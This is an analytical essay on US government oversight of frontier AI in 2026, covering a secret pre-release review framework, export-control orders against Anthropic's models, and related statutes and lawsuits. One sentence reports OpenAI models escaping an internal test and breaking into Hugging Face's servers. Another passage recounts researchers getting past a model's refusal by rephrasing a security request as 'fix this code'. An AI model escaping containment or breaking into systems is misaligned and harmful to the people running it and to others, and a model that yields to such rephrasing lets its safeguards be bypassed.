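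NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* treats the clause as more important, because it ruled out an "FDA for AI" after weeks of discussion. But it also points out that section 3(a) creates what a mandatory system would need most, a government test of when a model has become dangerous. If Congress wanted to make approval compulsory, it could attach legal consequences to the existing threshold.

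### What is known of the August framework

The order is only an outline, and the working rules are in the framework that the agencies completed at the end of July. On 3 August the White House announced that it had met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

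The next day, officials briefed invited companies at the White House, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Companies had already commented on a draft. Axios reported in September that they saw the final version at the briefing but were not allowed to scan or photograph it, so even the companies were essentially relying on memory. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

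Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who attended or heard about that meeting. They told Axios that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework therefore leaves out open-weight models, while the order does not distinguish closed models from open ones. The order also mentions only cyber capabilities, while "national security risks" could include much more, if the sources remembered the wording correctly. The framework apparently does not clearly define "state-of-the-art", so a developer slightly behind the leaders may have to ask whether its model is covered.

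The framework also has no process for companies to report publicly on harm that models cause before release. In July, before officials presented the framework, OpenAI models had escaped from an internal test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A review of unreleased models would be an obvious place to require reports of such incidents.

The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that some people in the industry complained that officials had given them little guidance, while others said this was because the framework would change with the technology. It was also unclear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the European Union declined to comment on this and Britain did not reply.

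Companies do not have to disclose whether they took part, and the government does not have to publish its results. OpenAI disclosed its participation in early September, when Sam Altman told Axios that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review. He called the process "productive". CBS News, which relayed the remark, did not report what the reviewers found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

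### The fight over publication

Officials have given few reasons for the secrecy. *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that the White House did not answer when Semafor asked for a reason. The Daily Signal heard two defences: that publication could harm national security and that the document was still evolving.

Neither defence is a very convincing reason to withhold the whole document. The order classifies only the benchmarking process. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told the Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the tests but none "to hide how the program works". As for the second defence, agencies often publish rules and amend them later.

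The secrecy could also weaken the review. Semafor found concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer, because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. Smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out, according to Stan (2026), *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework, according to Gold (2026), *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. Two advocacy groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, led the effort. The letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), warned that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government.

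Others tried the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, subject to exemptions. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed one request. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sent requests to four agencies on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) asked for the framework's text, participants, terms and legal authority, but not for the classified tests. It also cited a White House official who acknowledged in August that the framework was unclassified but added "that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

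The two sides reached an agreement in September under which Protect Democracy narrowed its request. The government then declined to produce the key documents anyway, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. In a letter of 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. The letter came with an index of the records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarised:

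- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July, with the title "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".
- A seven-page draft executive order, dated 24 May, includes a discussion of legal authority with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that identify trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model".

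The government claimed exemptions for the framework covering national security, information protected by a 2015 law on sharing cyber threats, and internal or privileged communications. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with what the official told reporters in August. Either the official was wrong then, or somebody classified some or all of the document later. As of its 6 November report, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

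The index also contains more information about the review than officials had given in public. The messages began the day before OpenAI opened its limited preview of GPT-5.6, five weeks before the framework was finished, and continued for more than six weeks after it was finished. The government says it identified the partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. So officials were repeatedly clearing named customers in writing.

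By early December, no one had reported that the framework had been published. The administration has been more open about a separate AI accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. On 3 December, the White House announced dates by which these companies would hire outside auditors and set minimum internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

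### The argument that this is licensing in fact

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, has made the fullest case that the review is voluntary "in name only". In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the center, he argues that the administration now acts like a licensing authority because it sets the standards for models and decides who gets them early and when the public can have them. He concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the steps together amount to one.

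Conner argues that the June action against Anthropic explains why a company would follow a request it could legally refuse. He calls the action an implicit threat to every later frontier model. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Conner also points to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI limited at the government's request and released widely only after a reported "green light".

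Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He objects to letting officials use this power in secret and without rules. Officials could, for instance, make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while letting a rival in which the president's family had invested release its own. Nobody has shown that anything like these hypothetical cases has happened, but under the present rules outsiders would probably have no way to find out. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) added that it was still unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

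People who disagree with Conner about regulation have reached a similar view. Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico, as quoted by PYMNTS, that the system was "almost vibes-based." He complained that officials had dismissed the risks for so long that they had not hired the experts needed to judge them.

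The index of withheld records, which came out after both of Conner's articles, strengthens part of the case. Written clearance of named customers is very close to a licence, at least for the partner phase. The evidence about public releases is weaker because it comes mainly from GPT-5.6, and the White House denied that it had given OpenAI permission or that OpenAI needed it.

The review also differs from licensing in a way that leaves companies worse off. A licence normally allows its holder to sell the product, but Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 three days after launch even though it had gone through government testing beforehand.

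### The argument that companies have a real choice

The order's text supports the view that the review is voluntary. A developer that hears nothing from the government can release its model, whereas under a licensing law it would have to wait. CSIS read the signed order as even less restrictive than the draft, and as a sign that the administration's accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible, were still in charge.

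Developers also helped shape the rules by sending edits on the draft framework, and they agreed to the final version. Because participation can stay confidential, a company that declines a review doesn't have to explain why publicly. Google apparently set its own terms for releasing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber.

Companies also benefit from taking part. The NSA knows things about real attacks that a private company can't easily learn, and its tests could reveal a danger before customers or criminals do. Giving hospitals, banks and utilities early access lowers the chance that a new model causes a disaster the public blames on its developer. A company that has shown officials its model and safeguards may also be less likely to get a sudden letter from the Commerce Department, although Fable 5 shows that this is no guarantee.

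Some of the companies' actions suggest that they value government testing. Altman said that working closely with the safety institutes of the United States, Britain and other countries would become more important as models improved. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to increase funding and support for the Commerce Department's testing centre, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). OpenAI probably wouldn't ask for this if it saw testing only as a burden, though it might prefer a well-funded civilian tester to the NSA.

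The benefits of taking part are hard to separate from the pressure to do so. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Public praise from a company that sells to federal agencies is therefore weak evidence that the company felt free to refuse.

The review is legally voluntary, and small developers can probably ignore it. For the largest closed-model companies, it worked much like an approval system in June and July 2026, before the framework was finished. Since then, nobody has reported a delay to a public release at the government's request, which could mean that officials have become less strict or that companies now settle everything in private. The clearest test of whether the review is voluntary in practice would be a leading developer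 that declined it, released a covered model and suffered no consequences, but no such case has become public.

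## Did export law allow the government to cut off access to a model?

Export law probably let the Commerce Department decide who could handle the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law is much less likely to have let the department stop people from using the models over the internet, which the order of 12 June did in practice. No court has ruled on this, because the customer that sued dropped its case once access came back.

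Congress and BIS wrote export law for goods, software and technical know-how that pass from one place or person to another, so it is hard to apply to a hosted model, which stays on its server.

### How an "is informed" letter works

BIS normally changes what needs a licence by amending the public Export Administration Regulations (EAR). It can also impose a licence requirement on a company immediately, without amending the EAR, by sending it an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment to control sales to particular customers in China, often before imposing a broader public restriction.

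The June letter took the same form but covered far more, since it applied to every "foreign person" in the world. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this legal term excludes US citizens, lawful permanent residents and companies incorporated in the United States. An Anthropic engineer with a green card could therefore keep working on the models, but a colleague on a temporary work visa could not.

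Anthropic could apply for licences through BIS's online portal, and the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which cites a copy of his letter seen by Bloomberg.

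A licence application would probably have failed, because under the regulation Lutnick cited, officials review requests with a presumption of denial. The requirement was therefore close to a ban, and Lutnick may have wanted that. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* account in which Dario Amodei told Lutnick on the evening of 12 June that the company could not offer the model under these terms, and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." If the account is right, Lutnick used a power over exports to take a product away from Americans, whom that power does not cover.

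### The two provisions that Lutnick cited

Until Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, commentators had to guess at its legal basis. Just Security correctly named ECRA but described the power to send such letters as aimed at weapons of mass destruction. The letter rested on two other provisions.

One provision, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence for "specific exports" of any item subject to the EAR. BIS must first find an unacceptable risk that the item will serve a "military-intelligence end use" or reach a "military-intelligence end user" in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a country under tighter US restrictions, such as Iran or North Korea.

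A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. Other government intelligence agencies come under a separate section. A military-intelligence end use covers only developing, producing, operating or maintaining certain military items in support of such an organisation. The Harvard Law Review essay criticises Lutnick for not explaining which end uses the models enabled. He arguably didn't have to, since a risk of diversion to the GRU itself would be enough.

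A worldwide requirement is harder to justify, but Lutnick could have argued under § 744.22(b) that any foreign account might end up working for the GRU. Paragraph (b) requires only that BIS find a risk, and "diversion" naturally includes a product that reaches Russia through a third country. Thezvi doubts that § 744.22 can support a worldwide requirement, because an exporter must think the item is intended for one of the listed countries. But that test is in paragraph (a), which applies to exporters who know where a product is going.

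Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave this finding some factual basis, but calls it unprecedented to apply the provision to every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. The phrase "specific exports" is a poor fit for a restriction that covers all exports to everyone.

The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of ECRA, covers emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. It helps Commerce in one respect, because it expressly lists "informing a person that a license is required" as an example of an interim control. But it allows these controls only on technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", meaning through an interagency process that includes a notice and comment period.

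Commerce does not seem to have followed that process for Fable 5, since the head of BIS testified in July that there had been no interagency review. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members, two from each party, had already asked on 18 June whether the department had completed the required process and, if not, on what basis it could bypass it. The wording on interim controls ties them to technology that officials have already identified, which would make it difficult for Commerce to defend using them on the grounds that the case was too urgent for a full process.

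Commerce also cannot use Section 4817 to control anything described in § 1702(b), a provision of the emergency-powers statute that protects "informational materials" such as publications and films. The Harvard Law Review essay treats this limit as one that applies to sanctions law but not to the EAR. That may be right for the EAR in general, but Lutnick cited § 4817 of ECRA, which includes the same limit. It is an open question whether a model or its answers count as informational materials.

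If a court rejected the § 4817 argument, Commerce could instead rely on § 744.22, which does not depend on the interagency process. Both provisions, however, require an export, reexport or transfer of something the EAR cover.

### Is the model a controlled item?

The EAR cover physical goods, software and technology. Technology here means information required to develop, produce or use another item. Because § 744.22 applies to any item subject to the EAR, Commerce did not first have to put Fable 5 on its list of specially controlled items.

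Export law applies most clearly to a model's weights, which Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls "the actual technology item itself". The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had listed weights as a controlled item, under the number 4E091. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), the entry covered closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and exporters needed a licence for every destination unless an exception applied.

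The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and stopped enforcing it, but BIS formally rescinded it only in November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A category for model weights therefore still existed in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, although both Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay describe the rule as already rescinded by June 2026. Lutnick didn't use the category, perhaps because the administration had denounced the rule as a burden on innovation. The category would not have helped much anyway, because it controlled copies of the weights and not the use of a hosted model.

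Lutnick's letter named the models themselves. Mayer Brown notes that if the controlled item is the model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, Commerce had never before claimed to control such an item. The definition of technology also seems to require that the information be needed for some other item, and the letter did not identify one. The definition includes the word "models", but that word has been there since at least 1996, long before anyone could have meant an AI system like Fable 5.

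### Is remote use an export?

Under the regulation, an export is "an actual shipment or transmission" out of the United States, including sending or taking an item out in any manner (Syfert's *15 C.F.R. § 734.13*). When Anthropic answers a prompt from abroad, it transmits the answer but not the model.

BIS had long treated this kind of service as outside its rules. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. Companies across the industry relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June. In guidance quoted by WilmerHale, BIS explained that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

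Commerce could fairly reply that those opinions did not consider anything like Fable 5. A customer who rents a server gets back the results of their own program, while Fable 5 can send back information the customer didn't have, possibly including a way to break into a computer. But this argument is about Fable 5's answers, and Lutnick restricted the model itself.

The letter used ordinary export terms, such as "sending or taking" the model and "release of the model". Thezvi argues that, read literally, it allowed Anthropic to keep answering prompts from servers in the United States, because no copy of the model would leave the country. But the post also calls it "absolutely bonkers" for Anthropic to try this, given the likely reaction. Lutnick's second letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, permitted the chosen partners "to access"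 Mythos 5. This wording makes it fairly clear that Commerce was treating access as something that needed its permission, although no regulation defined access as an export.

### Is a prompt a technology release?

For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce has to rely on the deemed-export rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a French citizen in California, the law treats this as an export to France. (If the person is now a permanent resident of another country, that country may count instead.)

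Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that "reveals" technology or source code, or receives either one in an oral or written exchange. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that "potential access" to technology is not a release because nothing has yet been revealed. The Harvard Law Review essay applies this to Fable 5, whose users never see the weights, architecture or source code, and concludes that calling a prompt and its answer a release of the model is "a considerable stretch".

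According to the essay, Commerce would probably respond by pointing to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Someone who sends Fable 5 a huge number of questions can use the replies to give a new model some of the same abilities. Anthropic has itself complained that DeepSeek and other foreign developers do this. Commerce would argue that if enough answers let a competitor reproduce what makes Fable 5 valuable, then giving people access to the model slowly releases the technology.

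The Harvard essay gives two answers. The first is that the possibility of distillation is still only potential access. The second is an analogy with ordinary software, which programmers write as readable source code and then convert into object code that a computer can run. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, though this is slow and difficult. The deemed-export rule nevertheless excludes object code. If BIS doesn't treat handing over a complete program as a release of its source code, it is hard to see why a model's outputs should count as a release of the model.

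The analogy is good but limited, because the exclusion covers only transfers to foreigners inside the United States. Sending object code abroad is still an export. For users abroad, Anthropic's better and simpler argument is that it sent them no part of the model.

Distillation also doesn't explain the scope of Lutnick's June order. Distillation takes a very large number of queries, so a limit on volume or a ban on particular foreign developers would have addressed it, but the order applied equally to a person asking one question about a recipe.

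### Does the exception for published software apply?

The EAR do not apply to software that is already widely available to the public. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this exception, § 734.7, "a plausible out" for Anthropic. The exception fits awkwardly because the public could use Fable 5 but couldn't get a copy of it, and only a few partners could use Mythos 5 at all. Anthropic would also have to argue that the model was widely available alongside its main defence, that users never received the model, and the two claims almost contradict each other.

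Commerce has the reverse problem, because the more broadly it defines a release, the stronger the published-software defence becomes. If answering a prompt releases a model, then Anthropic had been releasing Fable 5 to the general public for three days before the letter arrived.

### Four cases

The strength of the government's position depends a lot on who is receiving what.

| Case | What the person receives | Export or technology release? | Government's position |
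|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign employee in the US who handles the weights | The weights | Probably a deemed export | Strong |
| User abroad who sends a prompt | An answer | Only if the answer itself contains controlled technology | Weak |
| Foreign user in the US who sends a prompt | An answer | Only if the answer reveals controlled technology or source code | Weakest |
| Foreign user who gets a single dangerous output | Possibly attack code or instructions | Possibly, depending on the content | Plausible for that output |

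The employee's case is strong because someone with the weights can run the model without Anthropic. However, a company could argue that weights resemble object code, since computers run them and people can't read them, and so fall outside the deemed-export rule. None of the main commentators makes this argument, and both Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay treat weights as technology.

Rozenshtein also warned that a control on employees might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried officials. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 controls but kept Fable 5 from the public. He thus gave up part of the control on employees, which had the best legal support, while keeping the control on public access, which had the least.

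Server location matters for users abroad. If Anthropic or a cloud provider copied the weights to a data centre in another country, that would be an ordinary export, regardless of who sent the prompts. The government could require a licence for the copy without claiming that each of the model's answers is an export.

The government's legal case is weakest for foreign users in the United States, whom the June order covered as fully as it covered users in Moscow. When they use the model, no part of it leaves the country, and they receive less than a compiled program, which the deemed-export rule already excludes.

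### Dangerous outputs as technology

Rozenshtein offers the government an argument that avoids much of this difficulty. If "technology" means information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, some of a model's answers may be technology. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user the missing step in building a controlled hacking tool, Anthropic would have sent the user that information directly, so nobody would need to decide whether the user had received the model.

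This is probably the government's best argument, but it does not match what Lutnick wrote. The Harvard Law Review essay objects that he did not mention individual outputs or say which controlled items they might help someone build. It adds that answers the model hasn't yet given are, again, only potential access. Mayer Brown, however, allows for a narrow reading of the letter, in which BIS was targeting the models' offensive output and not claiming power over AI models in general.

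The argument also depends on what the model produced. Thezvi quotes Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, who had read the Amazon researchers' paper. In her account, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then turned its output, through several manual steps, into scripts that test the patches. Information about published flaws, or flaws invented for a test, would be a poor example of controlled technology, while an exploit for an unknown flaw in a real system would be a much better one.

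Even a good example would justify controlling only answers of that kind. Rozenshtein writes that to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the dangerous answers. That was the main factual dispute between the two sides, and Anthropic says CAISI's testers later agreed with it.

Some export lawyers were more sympathetic to the government. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that they exist for products like frontier models, which have both civilian and military uses. If a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous abilities, it is cautious to stop the deemed export first and settle the technical merits later. This is a reasonable case for having an emergency power, but Loveless assumes that using the model is a deemed export,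 which is the point in dispute.

### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026, five months before the letter, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would give BIS much of the power it later claimed. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the vote was 369 to 22, and BIS did not then consider cloud computing services to be exports.

The bill would amend ECRA to cover "remote access" as well as exports, reexports and transfers. The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as printed in the Congressional Record, defines remote access as a foreign person's access to a controlled item through a network, from somewhere other than where the item is. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. If a model counts as an item, the definition would cover a prompt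 from a foreign person in Paris or a foreign student in Boston, provided the server is somewhere else.

The Senate's version, S. 3519, might not cover either. PRIA's *Remote Access Security Act* describes it as controlling the use of rented cloud infrastructure to reach technology on the Commerce Control List. BIS had not put Fable 5 itself on that list, and someone who chats with a hosted model isn't renting infrastructure in the usual sense. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* recommends a broader definition.

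The House vote is evidence that existing law doesn't cover remote access, because legislators don't usually create a power that they think an agency already has. The bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, told the House that under current rules "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". But one chamber's opinion in 2026 can't settle the meaning of ECRA, which Congress passed in 2018. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden were more careful than Lawler when they introduced their version, saying that ECRA "does not explicitly address remote access" (Office of Sen. McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025)). Commerce could say that the bill only clarifies a power it already has. The House debate was also mostly about Chinese companies renting American chips.

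WilmerHale reports that BIS itself had advocated for the bill, apparently because it believed it needed a change in the statute. This is more telling, since it's awkward for an agency to ask Congress for a power and then use it before Congress has agreed.

BIS has since claimed some power over remote access to chips. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies remote access to a large amount of computing power (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). WilmerHale thinks it is unclear whether BIS has the statutory authority for all of this. Still, the rule has a firmer basis than the June letter, because it restricts how people use a physical product that somebody exports, whereas the department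 controlled the use of Fable 5, which Anthropic had kept.

The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee after the House vote, and by 18 November it had not become law. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court. Thezvi guessed that the company would probably win if a judge ruled on the merits, but that getting such a ruling would be difficult and suing would mostly end the chance of a settlement.

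One of Anthropic's customers sued instead. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, filed its complaint in federal court in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and called the model "integral" to building and operating its platform. Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under ECRA and the emergency-powers statute, and that Fable 5 and its outputs were protected informational materials. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement.

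Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. Legion then dropped the suit and the case was dismissed, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

The case could have continued after the government lifted the controls. Courts sometimes keep hearing challenges to abandoned policies, especially if officials could easily bring them back. Legion could have pointed out that Lutnick had conceded nothing about his authority, since he wrote only that a licence was "no longer required" in his letter of 30 June, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). But Legion had its model back, and continuing would have cost money for a ruling that mainly helped others. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said that the case "was never just about Legion"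 and that companies building on American AI still faced the same threat of arbitrary disruption.

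## Which other powers could the executive use, and what limits them?

Apart from export controls, the executive might use four powers against a model: emergency sanctions law, an order on foreign technology made under that law, the Defense Production Act, and its own purchasing. None of them clearly lets the president stop an American company from releasing a model to Americans. But they can do a company a lot of damage, and judges are reluctant to second-guess officials who cite national security. A company may therefore give in to a threat it could have beaten in court.

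### Emergency sanctions law

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis of most American sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president can then block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Presidents have already declared two emergencies that would suit AI models, one in 1994 over nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and one in 2015 over malicious cyber activity from abroad.

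One advantage of IEEPA over export law is that it covers services. The Treasury's Russia sanctions already extend to some cloud-based services, according to the Harvard Law Review. Officials could therefore use IEEPA to stop a developer from serving particular foreign customers without having to argue that using a model means exporting it.

Sales to Americans are much harder to restrict this way. When an American developer sells access to a hospital in Ohio, the transaction usually involves no foreign interest. Officials could point to the developer's foreign shareholders, since the Treasury defines an interest in property very broadly, but they would still have to explain why a threat from abroad required them to cut off the hospital. However, a sudden ban on foreign users could also take a model offline for Americans, as the June order did with Fable 5.

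The Supreme Court has also read IEEPA narrowly. In February 2026, it held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the statute's power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to impose tariffs.

The Berman Amendment, which bars restrictions on "informational materials," limits IEEPA as well as § 4817 of ECRA. Congress added it to IEEPA in 1988 and widened it in 1994 to cover any format. The Treasury applies the term only to materials that are already finished at the time of the transaction. On that reading, an answer that a model writes on request would not qualify, but a file of finished weights might. The amendment might then protect an open-weight release better than a hosted chatbot, even though officials can undo only the chatbot's release.

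The closest precedent is TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. In 2020 Trump used IEEPA to restrict it, but federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the restrictions, largely because of the Berman Amendment. Four years later Congress passed a law that required TikTok's owner to sell the app or leave the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in January 2025. The government had roughly the same security concerns both times, but the second time it had a statute written for the purpose.

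### Executive Order 13873

Trump signed Executive Order 13873 in May 2019 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). It lets the Commerce Secretary prohibit transactions in information technology supplied by companies under the control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", if the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk. Commerce used it in 2024 to ban the sale of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky.

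The Harvard essay calls this order an "even shakier" basis than export law for the action against Anthropic. The order targets imports rather than exports, and officials have to determine which countries or persons are adversaries. Anthropic doesn't fit because it is an American company selling its own product.

The order would fit a Chinese model much better. Commerce could probably bar American companies from buying hosted access from DeepSeek, for example, or from building a Chinese developer's model into their products. Commerce could not retrieve open weights that people had already downloaded. The Berman Amendment would also still apply, because the order depends on IEEPA.

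### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, to secure supplies for the military. The act lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them first when this serves the national defence. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, and collect information about industry. Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them.

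The Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic in February 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February at which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. He warned that if Anthropic refused, he might declare the company essential to national security and use the act, which is meant for compelling supply, to make it provide the model without its restrictions.

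The same act is hard to use to stop a release. Its allocation power is the best candidate, since Commerce's regulations allow directives that require a company to refrain from doing something. But before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that the government can't meet defence needs in a less disruptive way. A hosted model is not scarce in this sense, because one customer's access doesn't use it up. Officials might have a case if the Pentagon and the public were competing for the same computing capacity, but in June they were worried that too many people could use the model, not that there was a shortage.

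The act is more useful for gathering information. President Biden's order of October 2023 invoked it to make developers report their training plans, how they protected the weights, and their safety test results for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The threshold was only 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Critics argued that Congress had meant the act for surveys of industrial capacity, not for oversight of a technology, but no court ruled on this. BIS proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 and had not finished it when Trump revoked the order.

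Developers who had filed these reports were free to release their models. But a president could restore the requirement without a new law, which would give officials a legal right to much of the information developers now share voluntarily.

### Purchasing power and the designation of Anthropic

The government can decide what to buy and on what terms, so it could refuse to buy from developers that don't submit new models for testing. But the main procurement statute lets the president set policy for "economical and efficient" purchasing, and several appeals courts blocked Biden's vaccination rule for contractors' employees because they thought it had too little to do with that goal. A testing rule would be easier to defend if it covered only the models that agencies buy, rather than everything a developer releases.

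A harsher option is to exclude a supplier as a supply-chain risk. Hegseth did this to Anthropic on 3 March under two statutes, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) explains. 10 U.S.C. § 3252 protects defence systems, and 41 U.S.C. § 4713 applies across federal procurement. Both require a finding that somebody might sabotage or otherwise manipulate the technology. Just Security describes the power as narrow, meant for a small set of highly sensitive systems, and "not a sanctions authority".

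Trump and Hegseth announced much broader restrictions. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department later conceded in court that the § 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for civilian work.

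The Pentagon had not previously treated Anthropic's restrictions as a danger. It gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a contract worth up to $200 million. It then insisted on the "all lawful uses" term. Anthropic dropped all its restrictions except the two on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, because disputes under § 4713 go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The courts reached opposite results.

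Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum, which relied mainly on a since-abandoned claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to models it had already delivered. Lin also thought the government's conduct didn't fit a real fear of sabotage, because Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential, the Pentagon had kept negotiating after the ban, and officials were discussing the use of Mythos in sensitive settings. She held that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a hearing and exceeded its powers under § 3252. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) reports that she vacated the § 3252 designation and made her earlier injunction permanent.

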